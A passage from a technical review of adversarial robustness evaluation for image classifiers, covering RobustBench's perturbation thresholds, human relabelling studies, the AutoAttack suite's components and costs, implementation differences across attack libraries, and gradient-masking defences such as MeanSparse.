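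On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is 54/255 apart, nearly seven times the threshold. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the threshold. One such classifier picks the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and more than 2ε from any other. A perturbation of size ε leaves it within ε of its own class and more than ε from any other, so its label stays the same.

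They concluded that robustness and clean accuracy need not conflict, and that defended models lose accuracy because of how people train them. They acknowledge that they measured only the collections, not every image that could occur. This is a serious limitation for judging whether an image keeps its label, because an attacker doesn't have to reach another photograph in the collection, only some image that people would label differently.

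### Perturbations that change the label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, went looking for such images on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, picked the closest match and used it to guide a change within the threshold. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled altered digits mixed with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

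| ℓ∞ threshold | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed its label. A threshold of 0.3 would have passed the separation test, because the closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, more than twice the threshold. People nevertheless saw a different digit in a fifth of the altered images.

If 21% of digits can change their label within 0.3, a classifier that always agrees with people can keep the original label on at most 79%. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% for their MNIST model. The 79% limit is rough because it comes from a sample of 100 digits, but part of the model's score probably comes from ignoring changes that people notice. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the digits that people had relabelled at 0.3. An undefended network agreed with the new label on 33% of them, and a model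 adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none.

Proofs of robustness have the same weakness. One defence had a certified accuracy of 87% at a threshold of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered at this threshold, the defended model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof correctly showed that the model's answer stays constant within a region, but the right answer changes within that region.

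Choosing a better threshold can't fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A threshold of 19 would require a model to label both altered images "goldfinch", while a smaller threshold would allow it to misclassify the one with imperceptible noise.

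Under a distance without this problem, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every other image, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself.

Their evidence for colour photographs was indirect. They cited work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. These changes are three to four times the RobustBench thresholds. They expected the problem to appear in colour photographs once models became more robust.

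### A scaling law that levels off near 90%

By 2024, models had become more robust. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the model that leads RobustBench's main table and also asked how far the same approach could go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Then they fitted a formula to the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images:

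L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but E remains no matter how large both become. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is 0 when the synthetic images match real ones statistically. At an FID of 0, the fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two datasets left out of the fit.

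The exponents are small, so halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large (2 to the power 1/0.24), and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

To turn loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy under attack = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With unlimited size and perfect data, L falls to 0.48, and the line gives a predicted plateau of 90% accuracy. The plateau is lower under other assumptions. For images from one of their best generators, with an FID of 1.76, E is 0.56 and the same line gives 84%. A second formula, which treats data quality differently, has an E of 0.52 for perfect data, which corresponds to 87%. All three accuracies are for a PGD attack that usually leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

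Getting near the plateau would take too much computation in any case. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their leading model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

### Showing the attacked images to people

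A plateau in a fitted curve could result from the type of network or the training method. To test whether the images themselves caused the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions, marked each answer as low or high confidence, and then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions too.

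The three people recognised about 64% of the attacked images on average. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would reach 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid, meaning that they no longer showed their labelled class recognisably. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model. The rest were too unclear to label. Removing the 727 images changes the scores:

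| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Leading model's correct answers plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |

They concluded that attacks limited only by an ℓ∞ distance are flawed, and that a benchmark should use only images that still fit their label. They also found that the weaker attack used in training can produce images that no longer fit their label. When they ran it on a test picture of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. Models may therefore train on some images like this.

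The human test was small, and its labellers were not independent. They also made errors that the attack did not cause. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean images too. On the other hand, 90.46% is a generous figure for people, because AutoAttack's perturbations were meant to fool a network. Perturbations aimed at human vision within the same threshold might fool people more often. The match with the scaling law is suggestive but could be partly luck, since slightly different assumptions move the plateau by several points.

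The finding that some attacked images no longer fit their labels doesn't depend on that match. It also agrees with earlier work, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations fool people more easily when the network under attack is robust. Invalid images are therefore probably most common among the failures of the highest-ranked models.

### The highest attainable score

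A score above 90% is mathematically possible. RobustBench checks only whether the model gives the original label, so a model that keeps that label despite visible changes can outscore people, as the certified MNIST defence did. Yang and colleagues' classifier would score 100% on CIFAR-10 if someone built it with the test images and their labels. But a model that classifies images as people do would reach only around 90%, and above that level a higher score could mean that the model classifies altered images less accurately.

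The leading entry on RobustBench, at 73.71%, is still about 17 points below this level. Most of its failures are on images that people can recognise, so there is room for real improvement. Small differences in rank are harder to interpret. The first two entries are 0.61 points apart, or 61 images, while 727 of the leader's failures are on invalid images, which no longer match their original label. A model could overtake another by giving such images their original label more often.

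The corrected score of 79.49% can't resolve such cases. Bartoldson and colleagues selected the invalid images from their own model's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. A fair correction would apply the same human test to each entry, or use a common set of images that keep their labels under any attack within the threshold.

### Are the perturbations too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object to the thresholds for a different reason. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, they argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that a simple detector would catch them in practice.

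Their detector breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform. A standard classification method, such as a random forest, then learns to tell clean images from attacked ones by the strength of each pattern. Another version applies the transform to the network's internal outputs instead of the image. Lorenz and colleagues attacked an undefended network and multiplied the attack success rate by the share of attacked images that the detector missed. (They compute success rates over all images, not only those initially classified correctly.) With the image-based detector and a random forest, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

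| Attack | Success rate | Success rate after detection |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4% | 9.8% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 42.7% |

DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest perturbation that works, and the detector did little better than guessing on them.

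Lorenz and colleagues also ran their tests on ImageNet pictures reduced to three sizes. At 8/255, AutoAttack's success rate after detection fell from 11.0% at 32 by 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128, while DeepFool's stayed near 50%. They concluded that results on small pictures like those in CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger ones, and that too strong a benchmark could hold back methods that would be useful in practice. The 2024 abstract of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* adds that human observers can detect the perturbations too.

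AutoAttack's examples are easy to detect because the attack doesn't try to minimize its changes to an image. It uses the full threshold even against an undefended network that a much smaller change would fool. The strongest reply to this objection is that the score is still correct, because robust accuracy at 8/255 covers every perturbation up to that size, including the small ones that a detector misses. A model with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 has at least that accuracy at 1/255.

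The attackers in these experiments also didn't know about the detector. Under the white-box rule, they would know about it and could look for perturbations that fool the detector and the classifier at once. Mądry and colleagues had already complained that it was unclear what detection methods guarantee.

The detector also rejects some clean images, and the success rates don't count these false alarms. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published detection scores imply that the random forest rejected about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and about a third of clean ImageNet images at 32 by 32 pixels.

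The evidence on image size is also mixed, because larger images made detection easier at 8/255 but not at every threshold. At 1/255 on ImageNet, AutoAttack still fooled the network on nearly every image, and the image-based detector missed about half of the attacks at all three sizes. The version that uses the network's internal outputs missed only about 6%. Lorenz and colleagues tested no defended models, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a ranking of defences would change with resolution.

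Their criticism has had some influence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, repeats it, although it still calls AutoAttack an important benchmark. Its stated reason for using weaker attacks in its main tests is more practical. AutoAttack reduced nearly all undefended models to below 10% accuracy, which left too little difference between them to compare.

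## How does the standard attack suite decide that an image survives?

AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks behind RobustBench's scores, comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* by Croce and Hein (2020). They noticed that even researchers who followed the published guidelines sometimes tested their own defences badly, and they blamed this on having to retune the attacks for each defence. They recommend their suite as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

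### An automatic step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD. Under an ℓ∞ threshold, one PGD step is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, η is the step size, L is the loss, and P is the projection back to the nearest permitted image. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the threshold is 8 and η is 3. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 103, then 106, then 109, which P cuts back to 108.

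Whoever runs PGD has to choose the step size η, and the result depends heavily on it. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes. The loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so a long run was not much stronger than a short one. The best step size varied from model to model.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a value from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

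- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

At the first checkpoint, APGD keeps its step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. Whenever it halves the step size, it continues from the best image it has found. With a threshold of 8/255, seven halvings would shrink the steps from 16/255 to 0.125/255. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the path while the steps are large.

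Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best PGD version. Using APGD with a different loss lowered average robust accuracy to 48.53%.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The usual loss is cross-entropy. With logits z and correct class y, it is

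CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability p_y that the network gives the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, in which the correct class has weight p_y − 1 and every other class i has weight pᵢ. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, all of these weights are close to zero.

A designer can push a network's top probability close to 1, without changing any of its decisions, by multiplying its logits by a large constant. For an image with logits (5, 3, 1), where the first class is correct, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The weights are therefore −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, and PGD has a direction to follow. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives (500, 300, 100), and the second class now has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic, which networks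 commonly use, can't represent a number that small and rounds it to zero. Every weight becomes zero, so the sign of the gradient is zero and PGD never moves, even though the same adversarial examples still exist.

Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The denominator is the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. A constant factor multiplies the top and the bottom equally, so it cancels:

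| | Logits (5, 3, 1) | Logits (500, 300, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | first | first |
| Weight of the correct class in the cross-entropy gradient | −0.133 | 0 after rounding |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss (minus the lead) | −2 | −200 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the image correctly, and it turns positive once a wrong class takes the lead.

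The problem occurs in published models. One defence from 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and kept 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but the targeted DLR attack reduced it to 41.16%. When Croce and Hein divided that model's logits by a constant, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

### Aiming at nine wrong classes

The DLR loss above rewards the lead of any wrong class. An attack that uses it tends to push up whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, and that class may lie just out of reach while another is within the threshold. AutoAttack therefore chooses a target class t and uses

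targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because the old one would equal the numerator whenever the target is in third place. The loss would then stay at −1 however the image changed.

The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein compared this targeted version with an untargeted one that had five random restarts. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case by 12.5 points. According to their software page, the targeted versions became standard in August 2020.

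### The nearest boundary, and random squares

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-norm attack, which means it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. AutoAttack counts a success if that perturbation is within the threshold. At each step, FAB treats the network as linear around the current image and calculates how far away the target class's score would equal the correct class's. In the earlier example, where cat leads dog by 0.5 and there are 3,072 weights of size 0.01, that distance is 0.5 / 30.72, or about 4.2/255. A real network is not linear, so FAB moves towards the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats, taking 100 steps for each of nine target classes. The untargeted version would need the gradient of every logit at every step, which is too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

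Square Attack uses no gradients. It picks a square region of the image at random, changes the colours inside it as far as the threshold allows, and runs the model on the result. It keeps the change if it helped and discards it otherwise. The squares start at 80% of the picture and shrink as the search goes on. The attack stops after 5,000 queries.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) counted the cost of all four attacks in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. A backward pass, which computes a gradient, takes about as long as a forward pass:

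| Attack, in order | Runs per image | Iterations per run | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 100 | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

None of the attacks restarts from a second random point. A more expensive version, AutoAttack+, adds untargeted attacks with five restarts each.

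### Why the attacks run in sequence

The suite skips images that earlier attacks have broken, which saves time without changing the score. It runs the attack that needs the least computation first. An image broken by that attack takes at most 200 passes, while one that survives every attack takes 9,727.

Most of the running time still goes to images that survive. In one run on a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 93.27%, the first attack broke 1,937 images in half an hour, and the targeted APGD broke another 282 in three and a half hours. FAB broke one more in over six hours, and Square Attack broke none in thirteen. The last two attacks used 83% of the time and lowered the score by 0.01 points.

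*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2026 paper on adversarial robustness, omits FAB and cuts the attack steps from 100 to 40, and its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. This does little harm when every model in a comparison gets the same test. But half a point is almost as large as the gap between the first two entries in the main table, so scores from the reduced test should not be compared with the leaderboard's.

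Other models show why Croce and Hein wanted four different attacks. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 when each attack runs on the whole test set by itself:

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy*, without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
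| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial example for any image that the k-winners-take-all model had classified correctly. Targeted APGD was the most dependable attack. It came within 12 points of the best single attack on every deterministic model, while cross-entropy APGD was once 89 points behind.

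The attacks also succeeded on different images. For one version of bilateral adversarial training, 31.19% of the images survived the strongest single attack, but only 29.35% survived all four.

### What happened to published claims

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and 6 against ℓ2. They used the designers' weights where they could get them and otherwise retrained the models with the designers' code.

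AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had claimed for 48 of the 49 models. The median drop, calculated from the published tables, was 3.9 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. Some designers had used only part of the test set, which could explain a small difference for a single model but not drops this large.

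In the one exception, the model's robust accuracy was 0.03 points (three images) higher under AutoAttack than in its designers' own test. That test used 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack, or 36,000 steps per image, while AutoAttack computes at most 1,900 gradients per image.

The corrections changed the ranking substantially. Among 25 models tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial interpolation training had the highest claimed robust accuracy, 68.7%, and a version of bilateral adversarial training came second with 66.9%. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 36.45% and 26.93%, which placed the two models 17th and 22nd, well below the older model of Mądry and colleagues.

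The suite also has a version for randomised defences, which averages each gradient over 20 runs of the model. In all nine tests of such defences, it measured a lower accuracy than claimed, by more than 10 points in seven of them. RobustBench excludes randomised models, so it doesn't use this version.

Weak tests still give much higher accuracy figures than AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that models trained with a fast adversarial training method had 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a 50-step PGD attack, and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

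### How close does the suite come to the worst case?

For a few models, a proof limits how far a stronger attack could lower the score. The most robust MNIST model in the original study had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and kept 93.96% under AutoAttack, so no attack could lower its score by more than 0.64 points. Most leaderboard entries have no bound this tight.

The alternative is to rank the attacks themselves, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did in their benchmark *AttackBench*. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. They ran these on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, leaving out the weaker implementations on ImageNet. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

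For every image, Cinà and colleagues recorded the smallest adversarial distance that each attack found. Attacks such as APGD need a fixed threshold, so for these they searched for the smallest threshold at which the attack worked. Taking the smallest distance that any implementation found gave them the best available estimate of the worst case. They then scored each attack by its optimality:

optimality = (c·ε₀ − A) / (c·ε₀ − A*)

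Here c is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the distance at which the best combination of attacks has broken every image. A is the area under the attack's robustness curve up to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the best combination. An attack that finds no adversarial examples scores 0%, and one that matches the best combination on every image scores 100%.

For the five images with distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, clean accuracy is 80% and ε₀ is 12, so c·ε₀ is 9.6. The area under the best curve equals the average distance, which is 6. Suppose a weaker attack finds distances of 4, 8, 12 and 12 for the four images that the model classifies correctly. Its area is 7.2, and its optimality is (9.6 − 7.2) / (9.6 − 6), or 67%. This attack would break as many images as the best combination does at thresholds of 8/255 and 12/255, but fewer at others, such as 3/255 or 6/255.

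Targeted and untargeted APGD had the highest average optimality under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, at 97.6% and 97.5% respectively. On ImageNet, the best implementation of targeted APGD scored 99.2%. No attack scored 100% under any norm, which Cinà and colleagues take as an argument for combining attacks, as AutoAttack does.

These figures are reassuring about AutoAttack's main component, but they cannot be used to calculate the error in RobustBench's scores. The 97.6% optimality is an average over all thresholds, so it does not mean that the attack missed 2.4% of the adversarial examples. It also describes one attack, run with about a fifth of the passes that the full suite can use. Optimality is measured against 102 implementations, so it would not reveal an adversarial example that all of them missed.

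### The same attack in different software

AttackBench's more troubling result concerns code. Implementations of a single attack, APGD, had very different optimality scores:

| Dataset and norm | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | original code, 36.2% |
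| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97% | original code, 39.1% |

ART and AdvLib are libraries of attacks. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to one setting. ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes at large thresholds before it could try smaller ones. This is partly due to the benchmark's limit on passes, since extra restarts do no harm when testing at one threshold with time to spare. On ImageNet, the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. AutoAttack is less exposed to this weakness because its targeted attack also uses DLR.

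APGD also takes 10 steps by default in Torchattacks, another library, but 100 in AutoAttack, so "accuracy under APGD" in a paper could refer to either. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including an attack that crashed unless its starting points had fooled the model on every image.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up, advises checking an implementation before relying on it. It repeats the drop from 90.9% to 26% as a warning but does not mention that the drop applies to ℓ1. The same two implementations differed by 20 points under ℓ∞, the norm used in RobustBench's main table. RobustBench avoids the problem in its own scores by running the same code on every entry.

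### Stronger and cheaper successors

AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are not always the nearest ones, so on datasets with many classes it can leave out a nearer class. Suppose that one wrong class trails the correct class by 2 and closes the deficit by 1 for every unit the image moves, while another trails by 6 and closes it by 6 per unit. The image would have to move 2 units to reach the first class and only 1 to reach the second, but AutoAttack ranks the first class higher because its score is higher.

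MALT, the attack that Melamed and colleagues propose, takes the 100 highest-scoring classes and divides each one's deficit by how fast it shrinks. It then runs targeted APGD on the nine classes with the smallest results. On two ImageNet photographs that had survived AutoAttack, MALT succeeded with target classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

Replacing the whole suite with this one attack cuts the cost from 9,727 passes to 1,900. Melamed and colleagues tested it on nine defended models:

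| Dataset | Models | Change in robust accuracy | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | 0 to −0.07 points | 3.5 times |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5 | −0.02 to −0.06 points | 5 times |

MALT broke every image that AutoAttack had broken, plus up to seven more per model on CIFAR-100 and up to three more on ImageNet. The ranking of the models stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, MALT's method of choosing targets can't break any more images, because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes.

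Other successors also try to use computation better. The attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) adapts its starting directions to each model instead of choosing them at random. It also drops images that look hard to break and uses the saved iterations on the rest. Dropping an image can only make a model look more robust than it is, so the method works if the reallocated iterations break more images than the attack drops. The paper tests the attack on 35 defences for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100, and concludes that it is more efficient and more reliable than AutoAttack.

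*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) changes the loss again, using the gap between two classes' probabilities instead of their logits, and reports that its attack can outperform the best earlier single attacks. With logits of (500, 300, 100), however, that gap would round to 1 and stay there, so on its own such a loss is open to the same rounding problem as cross-entropy.

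Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case. Their ensembles of minimum-norm attacks match or beat AutoAttack on most of 13 defences.

MALT's tiny gains suggest that AutoAttack is close to the limit of what gradient attacks can find on adversarially trained models. They don't rule out a different kind of attack that does much better, and such attacks exist for some other defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. It found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences, and did about as well on the other 14, typically in half the time.

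## When do attacks make a defence look stronger than it is?

Some models make an attack much more likely to miss adversarial examples, so their accuracy under attack is well above their true robust accuracy. The usual reason is gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. The model's gradients therefore don't lead an attack to them. Testers respond with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence.

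### What hides the gradient

Rounded colour values and very large logits can both reduce the gradient to zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. A long chain of computations at test time may have usable gradients, but they take so much computation that testers often approximate them, and a poor approximation can point in the wrong direction.

Randomness buries the gradient in noise. Suppose that the true gradient for one colour value is +0.1, and that the defence's randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets the right sign 54% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Averaging over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT), shrinks the noise by the square root of the number of runs:

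| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right sign | 54% | 56% | 67% | 84% |

An attack with too few runs can therefore fail on a model that has no real robustness.

Gradients that are neither zero nor random can also mislead an attack. If one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the others, the attack follows that term and neglects the rest. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) reports that Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for this problem, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also reports that researchers found masked gradients in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training with separate loss terms for clean and attacked images, but only with certain batch sizes, learning rates and weightings of the terms.

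In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described masked gradients as a systematic failure and, by Talluri's count, broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Designers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. But Croce and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Tramèr and others broke many defences that had already been tested this way.

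### Why RobustBench flags some entries

K-winners-take-all, the defence by Xiao and colleagues that led to RobustBench's reliability flag, keeps the k largest outputs of each network layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, outputs of (5.0, 3.1, 3.0, 1.0) become (5.0, 3.1, 0, 0). If an attacker raises the third output by 0.2, the result jumps to (5.0, 0, 3.2, 0). The attacker could not have predicted this jump from the gradient, because the third output contributed nothing before it.

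Square Attack uses no gradients, so such jumps don't misdirect it. The claimed robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% when Square Attack had 30 restarts. Each restart tries a new random series of squares, so it can succeed on images where earlier runs failed by chance. RobustBench also links to an adaptive evaluation in which another version of the defence, with adversarial training and a different network, kept only 0.16% robust accuracy.

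AutoAttack's warning appears only when Square Attack, which runs last, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Allowing a small drop makes sense because a random search may find adversarial examples for a few more images even when the gradients are reliable.

The warning works only if Square Attack is strong enough to find the adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, and often it isn't. On the model of Mądry and colleagues, whose gradients are useful for attacks, Square Attack alone left an accuracy of 53.10%, nine points higher than the full suite did. A model could cause the gradient attacks to miss adversarial examples for a few percent of images, and Square Attack might miss most of them too.

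### MeanSparse: a gain that became a loss

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, describe an addition to models that have already had adversarial training. It needs no further training. They run the training images through the network once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in each channel, which is one of the parallel sets of outputs within a layer. Then they insert this operator before every activation function:

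output = μ if the input is within α·σ of μ; otherwise output = input

If a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and α is 0.25, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2.0, while 2.3 stays 2.3. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the label, yet an attacker can exploit small changes among them. Removing those changes should weaken the attack more than it reduces the classifier's accuracy.

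It also sets the gradient to zero for every value inside the band. If the values followed a bell curve, a band of a quarter of a standard deviation on each side would cover about 20% of them. The other 80% still pass a gradient back, so the model satisfies RobustBench's rule that gradients must in general be non-zero, even though the gradient an attack gets has parts missing at every layer.

The MeanSparse operator raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed its clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that the operator masks gradients, but defended it with two further tests. The model was also more robust against black-box attacks, and an adaptive attack that knew the operators' locations, means and variances lowered its accuracy only slightly.

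RobustBench lists a stronger test. It used both versions of APGD with BPDA, replacing the operator with something smoother when computing the gradient. (One simple choice is to act as if the operator returned its input unchanged.) All three MeanSparse entries on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables lost more than they had gained:

| Defence | Model it builds on | With the defence, AutoAttack | With the defence, later attack |
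|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% (rank 1) | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% (rank 4) | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% (rank 1) | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% (rank 11) | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The last row has the same pattern. Stable Neural ODE takes an existing model and adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The later attack was a transfer attack. It avoided the block by creating adversarial examples on the original model, which has ordinary gradients, and then trying them on the defended one.

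These figures remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but they don't quite prove that it makes a model weaker. Each is an upper bound, and a better attack could still lower the original model's score below that of its MeanSparse version. Amini and colleagues also reported gains of 2.56 points on ImageNet and 2.31 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. The BPDA attack took between 2.2 and 3.1 points off the other three entries, so those gains could disappear in the same way.

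Square Attack is too weak to rule out an overestimate of two or three points, which is why the flag did not trigger and why the black-box test was weak support. The way Amini and colleagues set α may also have contributed to the overestimate. They looked for the value that gave the highest accuracy under attack without reducing clean accuracy. A value can do as well in such a search by hiding adversarial examples from the attack as by removing them.

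### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan published a defence that seemed to offer robustness without adversarial training. They claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, close to or above the best known at the time.

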